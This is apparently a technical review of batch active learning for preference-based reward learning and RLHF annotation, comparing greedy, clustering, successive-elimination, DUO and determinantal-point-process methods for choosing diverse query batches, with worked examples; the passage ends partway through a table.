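# Choosing Many Preference Queries at Once: Diversity in Batch Reward Learning, Conjoint Choice Designs and RLHF Annotation

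## Why preference queries are asked in batches, and why the best ones overlap

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that infers from human feedback what people want a machine to do. It produces a reward function, which scores each possible behaviour, with higher scores for behaviour people like better. In preference-based reward learning, a person picks one of two options, and a program adjusts its estimate of the reward function to fit that choice. Roboticists have used the method to learn driving styles and arm movements. Developers of language models use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where annotators compare two responses to the same prompt. Marketing researchers use a closely related method when they ask consumers which of several products they would buy.

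Comparisons are attractive mainly because people can make them. Hardly anyone can reliably rate a robot's grasp on a scale of 0 to 10, as a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab points out. Even experts find it hard to demonstrate a good movement on a robot with many joints. But each answer to a comparison gives little information. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), which describes a software library for this kind of learning, gives the example of a car that speeds up at an intersection and a car that slows down. A person's choice between them yields at most one bit of information.

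It therefore helps to choose the questions carefully, and in active learning an algorithm chooses them. It searches a candidate pool of preference queries, each a question about which of two options a person prefers, for those whose answers should narrow down the reward function most. An algorithm that picks one query at a time can use every earlier answer, but one that must pick a batch of ten or fifty before any answer comes back needs some way to avoid asking the same thing repeatedly.

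### From answers to reward weights

*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) uses the standard set-up in robotics. The options are trajectories, which are short sequences of states and actions. A designer summarises each trajectory ξ by a list of numbers φ(ξ), called its features. In the paper's driving simulator, these are the distance to the closest lane, the speed, the heading angle and the distance to the other vehicle. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses the same kind of model for a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee, where the relevant features include the distance to a laptop, the distance to the human and how upright the cup stays.

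The reward is a weighted sum of the features:

R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + … + w_dφ_d(ξ)

The features are known and the weights w are not, so learning the reward means learning w. The Stanford post calls linearity a mild restriction because the features could be the outputs of a neural network. That is fair mathematically, but the robotics experiments used handcrafted features, and no number of answers can recover a feature the designer left out.

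Linearity brings a large simplification. A person who prefers trajectory A to trajectory B has w·φ(A) > w·φ(B), which is the same as w·ψ > 0, where

ψ = φ(A) − φ(B)

is the feature difference. Everything the model can learn from a query passes through ψ. Two queries may show quite different pairs of trajectories, but if their feature differences agree they are the same question. It also means that one can draw a query as a single point or arrow in feature space, and talk of two queries as near each other or far apart.

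People do not always pick the option with the higher reward, least of all when the two are close. The usual way to allow for this is a logistic model, often under the name Bradley–Terry:

P(the person picks A | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·ψ))

If w·ψ is 0, the options are equally attractive and the person picks A 50% of the time. This rises to about 73% at w·ψ = 1 and about 95% at w·ψ = 3.

What the algorithm keeps is a probability distribution over the possible weights, and it updates that distribution by Bayes' rule after each answer I (+1 for A, −1 for B):

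p(w | I) ∝ p(I | w) p(w)

Multiplying w by a positive constant never changes which option is better, so Biyik and colleagues confine w to vectors of length at most 1. The resulting distribution has no convenient formula, so they represent it by 1,000 weight vectors sampled with an adaptive Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that visits each region of weight space in proportion to its probability. For speed, they also replace the logistic curve with a simpler function, min(1, exp(I w·ψ)). This likelihood is 1 for a weight vector that agrees with the answer and falls exponentially with the size of the disagreement for one that doesn't. They estimate w by averaging the samples.

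### Scoring a single query

How much should an answer be expected to teach? The informativeness score that most of this literature now uses is the mutual information between the answer and the weights,

I(w; I) = H(w) − E[H(w | I)],

where H is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and the expectation runs over the two possible answers. This is the expected drop in uncertainty about the weights. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, rewrote it in a form that is easier to read:

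I(w; I) = H(I) − E[H(I | w)]

The first term is the algorithm's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the algorithm knew the person's weights exactly, which reflects how close the choice is for the person. A good query has a high first term and a low second one, so the answer is hard to predict but easy for the person to give.

A small case shows the arithmetic. Suppose half of the sampled weight vectors make A the choice with probability 0.9, and the other half make B the choice with probability 0.9. Overall the answer is a fifty-fifty matter, so H(I) is 1 bit. For any given weight vector the remaining uncertainty is that of a 90–10 split, about 0.47 bits. The score is 0.53 bits. If the person were perfectly reliable the score would rise to a full bit, and if the two options were identical it would fall to zero, because then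 the answer is pure noise whatever the weights. With M samples in hand the algorithm computes the score as

(1/M) Σ_I Σ_w P(I | w) log₂ [ M · P(I | w) / Σ_w′ P(I | w′) ],

that is, it compares the probability of each answer under one weight vector with the average probability of that answer under all of them.

In earlier work, *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues used a different score. They chose the query that removes the most "volume" from the distribution over weights, whichever way the person answers, by maximising the smaller of E[1 − p(A | w)] and E[1 − p(B | w)]. These two quantities always add up to 1, so the smaller cannot exceed one half. A query with two identical trajectories reaches exactly one half, so a question that teaches nothing is a global optimum. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues proved this in 2019 and argued that volume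 removal had worked in practice only because the optimiser tended to get stuck at some other, better query. They also give a milder example, in which the method asks whether a robot should move at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. In their simulations, with 100 random reward functions in each of four environments, choosing queries by mutual information led to faster learning in every environment. People in their user study (15 in simulation, 12 with a physical robot) also rated the mutual-information questions as easier.

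Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, still call the replacement the state of the art for reward models with few parameters. It is harder to use with large neural networks, which have far too many weights to sample directly, so Zhou and Biyik propose sampling within a small subspace of the weights.

### Why several queries go out together

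With a good score for single queries, the obvious procedure is to ask the best query, update, and ask the next best. The first objection to it is the wait. After every answer the algorithm has to draw new samples of w and solve a new optimisation problem while the person sits there. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, measured between 79 and 189 seconds per query in five simulated tasks, against roughly 4 to 6 seconds when the algorithm prepared ten queries together. When Biyik and colleagues repeated the measurement in 2024 with mutual information as the score, the one-at-a-time method took 36 to 146 seconds and batches about 3. (In a further task, with a simulated Fetch robot arm, the one-at-a-time method could not produce queries in a reasonable time at all.)

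These ratios somewhat overstate the benefit of batching. The one-at-a-time method built its trajectories from scratch by continuous optimisation, whereas the batch methods chose from 500,000 ready-made pairs, so part of the difference comes from the pool. Both papers acknowledge this, but argue that sampling the weights after every answer would be slow even with a ready-made pool, and that a batch of ten requires it only a tenth as often. That seems right, though neither paper measures how much of the difference would remain if the one-at-a-time method also used a pool.

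A batch can also go to several people at the same time. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give this as a practical merit of their batch algorithm. Biyik and colleagues add that the people must have the same or nearly the same preferences, because the algorithm pools their answers into one estimate of w.

Queries are also batched because the model takes time to retrain. Retraining is quick for a linear model with four weights, but for a neural network it can take up most of the total time. *BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) describes an extreme case in which a medical specialist labels a single scan, and the model must then retrain before a specialist is commissioned to label the next. Slow human labelling is another reason to use batches. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses batches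 of 50 in its tests on Anthropic's HH dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses, because labels arrive too slowly for asking one query at a time to be realistic.

The price is that the tenth query in a batch cannot benefit from the first nine answers. A sequential learner that discovers after three questions that a person does not care about speed will stop asking about speed. A batch learner finds out when the whole batch returns. In the simple linear test system of the 2018 paper, the sequential method duly learned more per query than every batch method. (It did worse in two of the other tasks, which the authors put down to the continuous optimiser getting stuck, so those results say little about batching as such.)

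The convergence guarantee in the same paper gives an idea of how many extra queries batching might need in the worst case. It covers two of the batch methods, and it holds only if the learner is allowed b times as many queries as a sequential learner would need, where b is the batch size. This is because the proof treats all but one query in each batch as worthless. Batching can do much better in practice. On MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, Kirsch and colleagues found that batches of ten performed close to one-at-a-time selection, provided the batches were well chosen.

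### The value of a batch as a whole

What one would like to maximise is the mutual information between the weights and all the answers in the batch together:

max over batches of k queries: H(w) − E[H(w | I₁, I₂, …, I_k)]

The information gained from a batch of queries is generally less than the sum of their individual scores. Each score measures what someone would learn from that query's answer without having seen the others, so the sum counts twice any information that two answers share. Kirsch and colleagues make this their central point.

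The earlier example shows how large the double counting can be. Half of the weight vectors favour A with probability 0.9, half favour B with probability 0.9, and the query scores 0.53 bits. If the same query is in the batch twice, the individual scores add up to 1.06 bits, although there is only 1 bit to learn, namely which half the true weights belong to. The joint score is 0.74 bits, so asking the query again adds only 0.21 bits.

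When answers are noisy, asking the same question again adds information because it helps average out the noise, and the joint objective rewards this. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities (2025)* shows a case in which Kirsch and colleagues' method picks the same point twice for this sort of reason, so maximizing joint mutual information does not guarantee a varied batch. The calculation also treats the two answers as independent given the weights, but a person who sees the same question twice in ten minutes will probably just repeat the first answer.

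Even if one accepts the joint objective as the right target, nobody can search it exhaustively. Biyik and colleagues begin by cutting the pool from 500,000 queries to the 200 with the highest individual scores. Choosing 10 of those 200 still leaves

C(200, 10) ≈ 2.25 × 10^16

possible batches. A computer that evaluated a million of them per second would need about 700 years. Nor is a single evaluation trivial, since ten two-way questions have 1,024 possible patterns of answers.

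One way around this is to build the batch greedily, each time adding the query that raises the joint score most. Kirsch and colleagues prove that their version of this procedure reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible joint score. The robotics papers use "greedy" for a cruder method that scores each query separately and takes the top k. This method treats the queries as independent, which Biyik and colleagues acknowledge they are not.

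The cruder procedure fails because it picks near-duplicates. A small change in a trajectory makes only a small change in ψ, and therefore in mutual information. So the nearest neighbours of the best query score nearly as high as it does, and a pool of half a million contains many of them. Cutting the pool to the 200 highest scorers makes the crowding worse, if anything. Kirsch and colleagues produced the effect on purpose, using a version of MNIST in which every image appears three times with slight random variations. Taking the ten highest scores at each step did worse there than choosing images at random. The effect was smaller on ordinary MNIST, where the median run needed 120 labelled images to reach 90% accuracy, compared with 90 images for joint selection.

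### Three queries

An example with two features makes the overlap easy to see. Let the first feature be a car's speed and the second its distance from the nearest vehicle, both in suitable units, and let the pool contain three queries with these feature differences and scores:

| Query | Feature difference ψ | Assumed score |
|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 1.0 |
| b | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.95 |
| c | (0, 0.8) | 0.7 |

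The scores are assumed values on a relative scale. In query a, the two trajectories differ only in speed. In query b, they differ almost as much in speed and very slightly in distance. In query c, they differ only in distance.

Leaving noise aside, a batch of a and c would reveal more than a batch of a and b, even though a and b have the highest individual scores, with a total of 1.95 against 1.70 for a and c. The answer to a depends on the sign of w₁, and the answer to b on the sign of 0.9w₁ + 0.1w₂. These answers differ only if w₂ has the opposite sign to w₁ and is more than nine times as large in magnitude. If every direction of w is equally likely beforehand, that happens about 3.5% of the time. Someone who already has the answer to a would therefore learn only about 0.22 bits from b, but a full bit from c.

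When answers are noisy, the contrast is weaker because b has some use as a check on the answer to a. But a batch of a and b still provides almost no information about the weight on distance, however reliable the person is. Including c lowers the individual score by 0.25 but adds a question about something new, so the algorithm needs a rule for deciding whether to include it. One such rule is to cluster the queries by their feature differences, and another is to weight whole sets of queries by a determinant.

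## Clustering and successive elimination in robot reward learning

Bıyık and Sadigh compared four rules for choosing a batch. One simply takes the highest scores, and the other three use the distance between feature differences to avoid repetition. All four fit into the same procedure:

1. Sample 500,000 pairs of trajectories at random and compute ψ for each pair. (Bıyık and Sadigh did this once and reused the pool throughout.)
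2. Draw 1,000 weight vectors from the current distribution over w.
3. Score every query in the pool on its own and keep the 200 with the highest scores.
4. Choose ten of the 200.
5. Collect the ten answers, update the distribution and go back to step 2.

The rules differ only in step 4. The score in this 2018 work is volume removal rather than mutual information, and the first batch is random.

Step 3 discards 99.96% of the pool without regard to diversity. If the remaining 200 queries all lay close together, no rule could select a varied batch from them. Bıyık and Sadigh fixed the shortlist at twenty times the batch size and did not report results for other lengths.

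### The four rules

Greedy selection, the crude method from the previous section, takes the ten queries with the highest scores. Medoid selection sorts the 200 queries into ten clusters, using the straight-line distance between their feature differences, and takes the medoid of each cluster, which is the query with the smallest average distance to the rest. The better-known k-means algorithm would represent each cluster by its centroid, the average of its members, but a centroid is usually not one of the 200 queries and may have a low score. Biyik and colleagues add that it may not correspond to any pair of trajectories.

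Medoids sit in the middle of their clusters, so two of them can be closer together than they need to be. Boundary medoid selection is meant to spread them out. It drops every query inside the convex hull of the shortlist, the smallest convex shape that contains all 200 points, and clusters only the queries on the surface. In the paper's illustration, with 16 queries and two features, seven queries lie on the hull and the algorithm picks five. How well this works must depend on the number of features. With two features, there may be only about a dozen queries on the hull of a shortlist of 200, hardly more than the batch needs, whereas with many features nearly every query is on the hull and the method becomes ordinary medoid selection.

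Neither of the medoid rules uses the scores again once the shortlist exists. Successive elimination uses them at every step:

1. Find the two queries in the shortlist that are closest together.
2. Delete the one with the lower score.
3. Repeat until ten queries are left.

Successive elimination gets from 200 queries to ten by deleting 190, one at a time. Bıyık and Sadigh relate this task to max-sum diversification, the problem of finding the ten points with the largest average distance between them. That problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly, and successive elimination is a shortcut. They also noticed that successive elimination resembles a Matérn process, a statistical model for points that never lie too close together, so they suggested determinantal point processes as a next step.

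### The rules at work on queries a, b and c

The three queries from the earlier example have feature differences (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1) and (0, 0.8), and scores 1.0, 0.95 and 0.7. Suppose the batch has room for two.

Greedy selection takes a and b, which both ask about speed. For successive elimination, the distances matter:

| Pair | Distance between feature differences |
|---|---|
| a and b | 0.14 |
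| b and c | 1.14 |
| a and c | 1.28 |

Queries a and b are the closest pair. Query b has the lower score, so the algorithm deletes it and keeps a and c, the batch that also covers distance. Medoid selection would put a and b in one cluster and c in another. But both members of a two-query cluster are equally good medoids, so it could return either a and c or b and c.

Successive elimination can also choose practically the same question twice, because swapping the two trajectories in a query reverses the sign of ψ. We can see this by adding a fourth query d, with feature difference (−0.95, 0) and a score of 0.97. It is practically query a with the two cars shown in the opposite order. The algorithm first deletes b, as before. The remaining distances are 1.24 between c and d, 1.28 between a and c, and 1.95 between a and d. Since c and d are the closest pair and c has the lower score, the algorithm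 deletes c, leaving a and d as the final batch.

This could happen quite often. If a program draws both trajectories of each pair at random, the pool will contain about as many queries near −ψ as near ψ, and both kinds are equally informative. One remedy would be to use the smaller of ‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖ and ‖ψᵢ + ψⱼ‖ as the distance. In the example, a and d would then be 0.05 apart, the algorithm would delete d and then b, and the batch would again be a and c.

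Length causes a similar though milder problem. The feature differences (1, 0) and (2, 0) are one unit apart, although a person's answer to either query reveals only the sign of the weight on speed. The query with the longer difference is easier to answer, so the two are not quite equivalent when the person makes mistakes. The distance also depends on the units the designer chooses for the features. Straight-line distance between feature differences is a reasonable measure of redundancy, but it doesn't directly measure how much information two queries share.

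### What the simulations found

To test the rules, Bıyık and Sadigh drew a random weight vector as the truth, let a simulated person answer according to it, and tracked how close the estimate came. Their alignment metric is the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the estimated ones:

m = w_true·ŵ / (‖w_true‖ ‖ŵ‖)

It is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The length of w doesn't matter here.

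The most careful comparison uses a system described as linear and dynamical, though it has no real dynamics because its matrices are set so that the control input is itself the feature vector. This makes the test clean, since the features cover their range evenly and no peculiarity of a robot can favour one selection rule over another. The simulated person answers with logistic noise. Over ten runs, successive elimination did best, followed by boundary medoids, medoids and greedy selection, and all four did better than choosing queries at random.

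The three rules that use distance all beat greedy selection at p < 0.05, and successive elimination beat medoids at the same level. For the other comparisons, including successive elimination against boundary medoids, Bıyık and Sadigh report p < 0.13 and call the result "somewhat significant", which most statisticians would not. The p-values may also be too low. They come from Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which compare paired results, over ten runs and nine different numbers of queries. The description suggests that the tests counted the nine results from each run as separate evidence, which would overstate the sample size. Those results are far from independent, because a run that is ahead after 30 queries will usually still be ahead after 40.

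The results on the five control tasks are less clear. The tasks were a driving simulator, a spacecraft landing on a pad, a car climbing a hill, a swimming robot and a robot tossing an object towards one of two baskets. Designers described each task with a handful of features (for the lander, for instance, the final heading angle, the distance to the pad, the total rotation, the path length, the final vertical speed and the flight duration). The simulated person made no mistakes in these tasks. Successive elimination did better than the other batch rules on the hill-climbing car and the tosser. On the other three tasks, the authors found it difficult to tell the batch rules apart.

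The 2018 evidence supports using a distance-based rule instead of taking the ten highest-scoring queries, and gives weaker support for successive elimination as the best such rule. Biyik and colleagues later found the same order among the four rules with mutual information as the score and 100 reward functions per task, so the order is unlikely to be specific to volume removal.

### How much of the speed comes from batching

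Diversity costs almost no computing time. Bıyık and Sadigh measured these average times per query, in seconds. The last column runs from the fastest of the four batch rules to the slowest:

| Task | One at a time | Batches of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 79.2 | 5.3 to 5.7 |
| Lunar Lander | 177.4 | 4.1 to 4.2 |
| Mountain Car | 96.4 | 3.8 to 4.0 |
| Swimmer | 188.9 | 3.8 to 4.1 |
| Tosser | 149.3 | 3.8 to 4.3 |

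The running times of the four batch rules differ by at most half a second, because finding close pairs among 200 points takes little time compared with sampling the weights and scoring half a million queries.

The much larger gap between the batch rules and the one-at-a-time method reflects both batching and the switch from a continuous search to a fixed pool. Nobody timed a one-at-a-time method on the pool, but the table allows a rough estimate. Bıyık and colleagues report dividing the time for a batch by ten in their 2024 measurements. If the 2018 figures were calculated the same way, a whole batch took about 55 seconds in Driver and 41 in Lunar Lander. A one-at-a-time learner using the pool would need nearly that long for every query, since it too must sample the weights and score the pool. With the continuous search, Bıyık and Sadigh measured 79.2 seconds per query in Driver and 177.4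 in Lunar Lander.

On this estimate, batching makes the learner faster by a factor of about ten in either task, which equals the batch size. The measured speedups are about 14 times for Driver and 43 times for Lunar Lander, and the excess over ten comes from replacing the continuous search with a pool.

The estimate supports the authors' reply that a pool alone would not make the one-at-a-time method fast, since 41 seconds is still a long wait between questions. They add that the method should learn less from each query with a fixed pool than with a perfect continuous search. That may be true in principle, but their continuous search did badly enough in Lunar Lander and Tosser that a pool might well have helped.

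With batches of ten, the person still waits for most of a minute after every ten answers. Bıyık and Sadigh suggest starting with small batches and making them larger later, because early answers are the most informative and the learner benefits most from frequent updates at that stage.

### The user study

Bıyık and Sadigh also tried the method on ten people, none of whom had used the driving or tossing simulators before. Each answered 150 queries per simulator, in batches of ten selected by successive elimination with volume removal as the score.

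In the driving simulator, people were told to aim for safe and efficient driving, and most of them had similar learned weights. Of the two exceptions, one preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and the other saw some of the collisions as near misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed. The distributions over these two people's weights also remained wider than those for the rest. People differed more in the tossing task, where they could aim at either basket. Three preferred the nearer basket. Some preferred the far one but would accept the near one over a miss, while others preferred a long miss to landing in the near basket, because it was at least an attempt at the far one.

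The authors looked at the behaviour that the learned rewards produced and judged that about 70 queries were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for tossing.

The study shows that people can complete 150 comparisons of this kind and that the resulting weights make sense given what they said they wanted. Because the study tested only successive elimination, it cannot show that this method works better with people than greedy selection, or even than random questions. When the answers come from a person, there is also no true weight vector to compare the learned weights with. Checking whether the weights predicted held-out answers from each person would have been one way to test them, but the paper reports no such test.

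### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The convergence guarantee mentioned earlier covers greedy selection and successive elimination. Its benchmark is the best adaptive strategy, the best possible way of choosing each question in the light of all earlier answers. Bıyık and Sadigh prove that either rule removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as this strategy does, provided it may ask

b ln(1/ε)

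times as many queries, where b is the batch size. For ε = 0.05 and batches of ten, the factor is about 30. If the best strategy used 20 questions, the theorem would promise 95% of its volume removal after about 600.

The proof starts from a bound that Sadigh and colleagues had already derived for a learner that asks the single best query each time, in which the factor is ln(1/ε). Greedy selection always includes the best query because it takes the top ten. Successive elimination includes it too, because it only deletes the lower-scoring query of a pair. So every batch contains the query that a one-at-a-time learner would have asked. Bıyık and Sadigh then make the pessimistic assumption that the other b − 1 queries remove nothing, which gives the extra factor of b.

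The theorem therefore cannot be an argument for diversity. The same proof would work for a batch made up of the best query and nine blank questions. Greedy selection gets exactly the same guarantee as successive elimination, although it was the worst of the four rules in the simulations. The two medoid rules get no guarantee, although they did better than greedy selection, because the best query may not be the medoid of its cluster and can drop out. (One could give them the guarantee too, just by always adding the best query to the batch.)

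The theorem also assumes favourable conditions. It ignores errors from using a finite pool, approximating the distribution by samples and optimising imperfectly, and it assumes that the person's mistakes follow the logistic model exactly.

Measuring progress by volume has a more basic problem, which is that a query with two identical trajectories removes as much volume as any query can. Each answer to such a query halves the unnormalised distribution everywhere, so its volume falls but its shape stays the same. A learner that asked only such queries would satisfy the bound without learning anything about w. The main text of the 2024 journal version, which uses mutual information instead, does not include the theorem.

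### Coverage of raw states in B-Pref

These methods all depend on features. When the reward function is a neural network that takes in the robot's raw state, there is no ψ to cluster, so one has to define similarity between queries another way.

Early work with neural networks mostly ignored diversity within a batch. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the algorithm picked the pairs of clips on which several reward networks disagreed most. This method considered only how informative each pair was on its own, and in some tasks it made performance worse. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), few researchers have tried to choose diverse batches because the computation is intractable.

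Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) ran one of the direct tests in *B-Pref*, a benchmark in which a program answers queries in place of a person, according to a known reward. They used PEBBLE, an algorithm that alternates between training a robot's behaviour on the current reward model and asking for more comparisons to improve that model. The reward model was an ensemble of three neural networks, and the task was to teach a simulated four-legged robot to walk. They ran each method ten times, with total budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 queries in sessions of 100 and 200.

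They compared six ways of choosing the queries:

- at random;
- by disagreement, meaning the variance of the three networks' predictions;
- by entropy, which favours queries whose predicted answer is close to fifty-fifty;
- by coverage;
- by disagreement, with coverage applied to the queries that pass;
- by entropy, with coverage applied in the same way.

The coverage method joins all the states in both clips of a query into one vector. Each clip lasted 50 time steps in this task, so the vector contains 100 states. The algorithm then picks queries one after another so that no candidate is very far from the nearest picked query, again using straight-line distance. The two hybrid methods resemble the shortlist of Bıyık and Sadigh, since they first select for informativeness and then for spread.

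Coverage did no better than random choice and took longer to compute. Disagreement and entropy, each used alone, beat all the other methods, including the hybrids. So adding diversity to a good score did not help, and apparently hurt. Lee and colleagues also found that a simulated teacher would call the two clips equally good more often with disagreement and entropy than with the other methods, yet robots trained with those two still learned to walk better.

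This result is limited evidence against diversity because the test covers only one task and, more importantly, uses a measure of distance that has little to do with reward. Suppose that in one query the robot falls on its left side in the first clip and walks in the second, and that another query is the same except that the robot falls on its right side. A person who wants the robot to walk will treat these as the same question, but their raw states are far apart, so coverage would readily select both. Even shifting the same walking movement by half a step gives a different sequence of states. Conversely, two clips may differ only in whether a foot touches an obstacle, which changes few of the numbers but may be what the person cares about.

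In the linear model used in the robotics experiments, two queries with the same feature difference ψ are the same question, but sequences of raw states have no similar property. B-Pref's result is therefore evidence against spreading queries out in state space, but it is little evidence about clustering by feature differences.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in their distance. Swapping the two clips in a query changes the vector, even though the question stays the same. They note that Bıyık and Sadigh did not handle this either, and they expect the effect to be small because the same two clips will rarely appear in both orders. That may be true of exact swaps, but their reasoning doesn't cover near-duplicates in reverse order, such as query d above.

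### Clustering by predicted reward in DUO

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) take up the objection to raw states in *DUO*. They argue that many trajectories that look different have similar value, so a learner that spreads its queries over the state space may ask about many different ways of failing. They wanted a distance that reflects reward without requiring handcrafted features.

They solve this with the reward model that the robot has learned so far. For each time step, the model predicts a reward for each clip, and the algorithm takes the difference, so a query with 50-step clips becomes a list of 50 numbers. As the paper points out, ψ, a linear feature difference, adds up over time and keeps the features separate, whereas the list of reward differences adds up over the features and keeps the time steps separate.

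The name DUO stands for diverse, uncertain and on-policy, and the algorithm works through these in reverse order.

1. It draws trajectories that the robot's current policy would be likely to produce. To do this, it adds up the log-probabilities of the actions in each stored trajectory, O(τ) = Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ), and draws only from those above the average, with the most likely ones coming up most often. It then cuts them into clips and pairs the clips at random.
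2. It drops every query on which all the reward networks predict the same answer. Among the rest, it keeps those where the gap between the highest and the lowest predicted probability is largest. If three networks give the first clip a 30%, 50% and 80% chance of being preferred, the gap is 0.5.
3. It clusters the remaining queries with k-means, using the predicted reward differences, and asks the query closest to each cluster centre.

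The algorithm sets the number of clusters by the elbow method, adding clusters until another one would make little difference to how tightly the queries fit within them. When many candidates are alike, the session uses fewer queries and leaves the rest of the budget for later.

Feng and colleagues tested DUO on seven simulated tasks, with five runs each and a program in place of the person. They compared it with PEBBLE and four methods that build on PEBBLE.

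| Task | Query budget | Result for DUO |
|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | 200 | ahead |
| Cheetah run | 200 | slightly behind one competitor, QPA |
| Quadruped walk | 1,000 | well ahead |
| Sweep into | 10,000 | ahead |
| Drawer open | 4,000 | ahead |
| Door open | 4,000 or 5,000 | similar final result, faster learning |
| Window open | 400 | ahead |

On Quadruped walk, a robot trained with DUO performed almost as well as one trained directly on the true reward. On Door open, DUO used about 2,760 queries, while the other methods needed almost their whole budget. The figure and the text give different budgets for Door open.

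These are good results, but DUO differs from PEBBLE in where its clips come from, how it scores queries and how it spreads them out, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clustering. QPA, the only competitor that beat DUO anywhere, also favours clips close to the current policy. The DUO paper's ablation tests, which removed one component at a time, suggest that each contributes something, including the clustering.

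DUO also differs from its competitors in timing. It often asks fewer questions per session, so its budget lasts longer and it still receives answers after theirs have run out. Late answers can be more useful because they concern the behaviour of a robot that has already learned something. Feng and colleagues saw this problem and reran Quadruped walk with the competitors' questions spread over a similar period. All the competitors improved, although DUO remained ahead, so part of its advantage on this task came from the schedule. This can be seen as a merit of clustering, because the algorithm produced the better schedule automatically. But it is a different merit from asking more varied questions, and a simple change to PEBBLE's settings gives some of the same benefit.

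The study with a real person had only one user, who already knew the task. The user answered 150 queries for PEBBLE and 150 for DUO, trying to teach the four-legged robot to stand up and wave its right hind leg. In ten trials of the trained robots, DUO's succeeded every time and PEBBLE's could hardly stand. The difference is large, but the trials measure how reliably a trained robot performs, not how often training would produce the same result.

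Predicted reward can misjudge redundancy because it depends on a model that is still wrong. Suppose the current estimate of the weights is (1, 1.25). The predicted reward difference is then 1 for query a and 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 for query c. The two queries are treated as identical, although one is about speed and the other about distance, and their answers would correct different parts of the estimate. An exact match is unlikely with 50 time steps, since the whole list of differences would have to match, but the risk of confusing different queries is greatest early in training, when the model is least accurate. Feng and colleagues concede that their representation may miss some features of the trajectories, and they conjecture that it captures what matters for learning the reward.

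B-Pref and DUO reach opposite conclusions about diversity with the same base algorithm and the same walking robot. This may well be because they measure distance differently, but the main experiments cannot establish that, since DUO also changed the source of the clips, the score and the schedule. Testing it would require running PEBBLE with a fixed score and schedule and varying only the space in which the algorithm measures distance.

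## Batches from determinantal point processes

The clustering rules and successive elimination first build a shortlist by informativeness, then thin it out by distance to reduce repetition. A determinantal point process (DPP) combines informativeness and repetition in a single number for each possible batch. Bıyık, Anari and colleagues (2019) proposed this for active learning in general in *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* and tried it on robot rewards in an appendix. Biyik and colleagues made it the main method of their 2024 paper.

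### Why a determinant penalises repetition

A DPP is a probability distribution over the subsets of a pool. It starts from a symmetric table of numbers L, called the kernel, with one row and one column for each query. The diagonal entry L_ii says how desirable query i is on its own, and L_ij reflects how similar queries i and j are. The probability of a subset A is proportional to a determinant,

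P(A) ∝ det(L_A),

where L_A keeps only the rows and columns that belong to the queries in A. For two queries this is

det(L_A) = L_ii L_jj − L_ij²

The first term rewards desirable queries. The second term is never negative, so similarity can only make a pair less likely.

The 2019 preprint gives the clearest geometric explanation of this. Each query is represented by an arrow, with longer arrows for more desirable queries and smaller angles between the arrows of more similar queries. The determinant for two queries is the squared area of the parallelogram that their arrows span. This area is large when the arrows are long and at right angles, and it shrinks almost to zero as they approach the same direction.

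With three queries the area becomes a volume, and with larger batches a higher-dimensional volume. An arrow that lies close to the plane of two others adds little volume, even if it isn't close to either of them. The determinant therefore also penalises a query that several others jointly make redundant. Successive elimination cannot do this because it compares only two queries at a time.

Subsets drawn from an ordinary DPP vary in size, which is awkward for someone who wants exactly ten queries. A k-DPP uses the same formula but considers only subsets of size k. The robotics papers use k-DPPs throughout.

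### The kernel

The kernel needs a measure of similarity and a way to bring in the scores. For similarity, Biyik and colleagues use a Gaussian function of the distance between feature differences,

S_ij = exp(−‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

and they multiply it by the two scores:

L_ij = qᵢ^(γ/α) · S_ij · qⱼ^(γ/α)

Here qᵢ is the informativeness score of query i. The 2024 paper uses the query's mutual information with the weights, and the 2019 preprint uses its expected volume removal. This form of kernel never produces a negative determinant, so every batch has a valid probability.

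The parameter σ sets the distance at which two queries stop counting as similar. S is 1 for queries with identical feature differences, 0.61 for queries σ apart, 0.14 at 2σ and 0.01 at 3σ. Both papers set σ to the expected distance between the two nearest of k points scattered at random in a box with sides of length 1 and one dimension per feature. For ten queries and four features, this is roughly 0.26.

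The rule saves the user a round of tuning, but it does not depend on the actual queries. If the designer measures speed in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second, the distances between queries change but σ stays the same. Even if features are scaled to run from 0 to 1, their differences run from −1 to 1, so the box in the rule is half as wide as the space it represents.

The other two parameters make more sense in a slightly more general version of the DPP, in which the probability of a batch is proportional to det(L_A)^α. Writing out the determinant gives

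P(A) ∝ (product of the scores in A)^(2γ) · det(S_A)^α

So γ is the weight on the informativeness scores and α is the weight on diversity. If one batch is twice as likely as another at α = 1 purely because it is more varied, it is four times as likely at α = 2. Setting either weight to zero removes the influence of that factor.

### The kernel applied to a, b and c

The three queries from earlier have feature differences (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1) and (0, 0.8), and scores 1.0, 0.95 and 0.7. Let σ be 0.5, close to the 0.52 that the rule gives for two queries and two features, and let α and γ both be 1. These are the results for batches of two:

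| Batch | Similarity S | Determinant | Probability in a k-DPP with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.96 | 0.07 | 7% |
| a and c | 0.04 | 0.49 | 49% |
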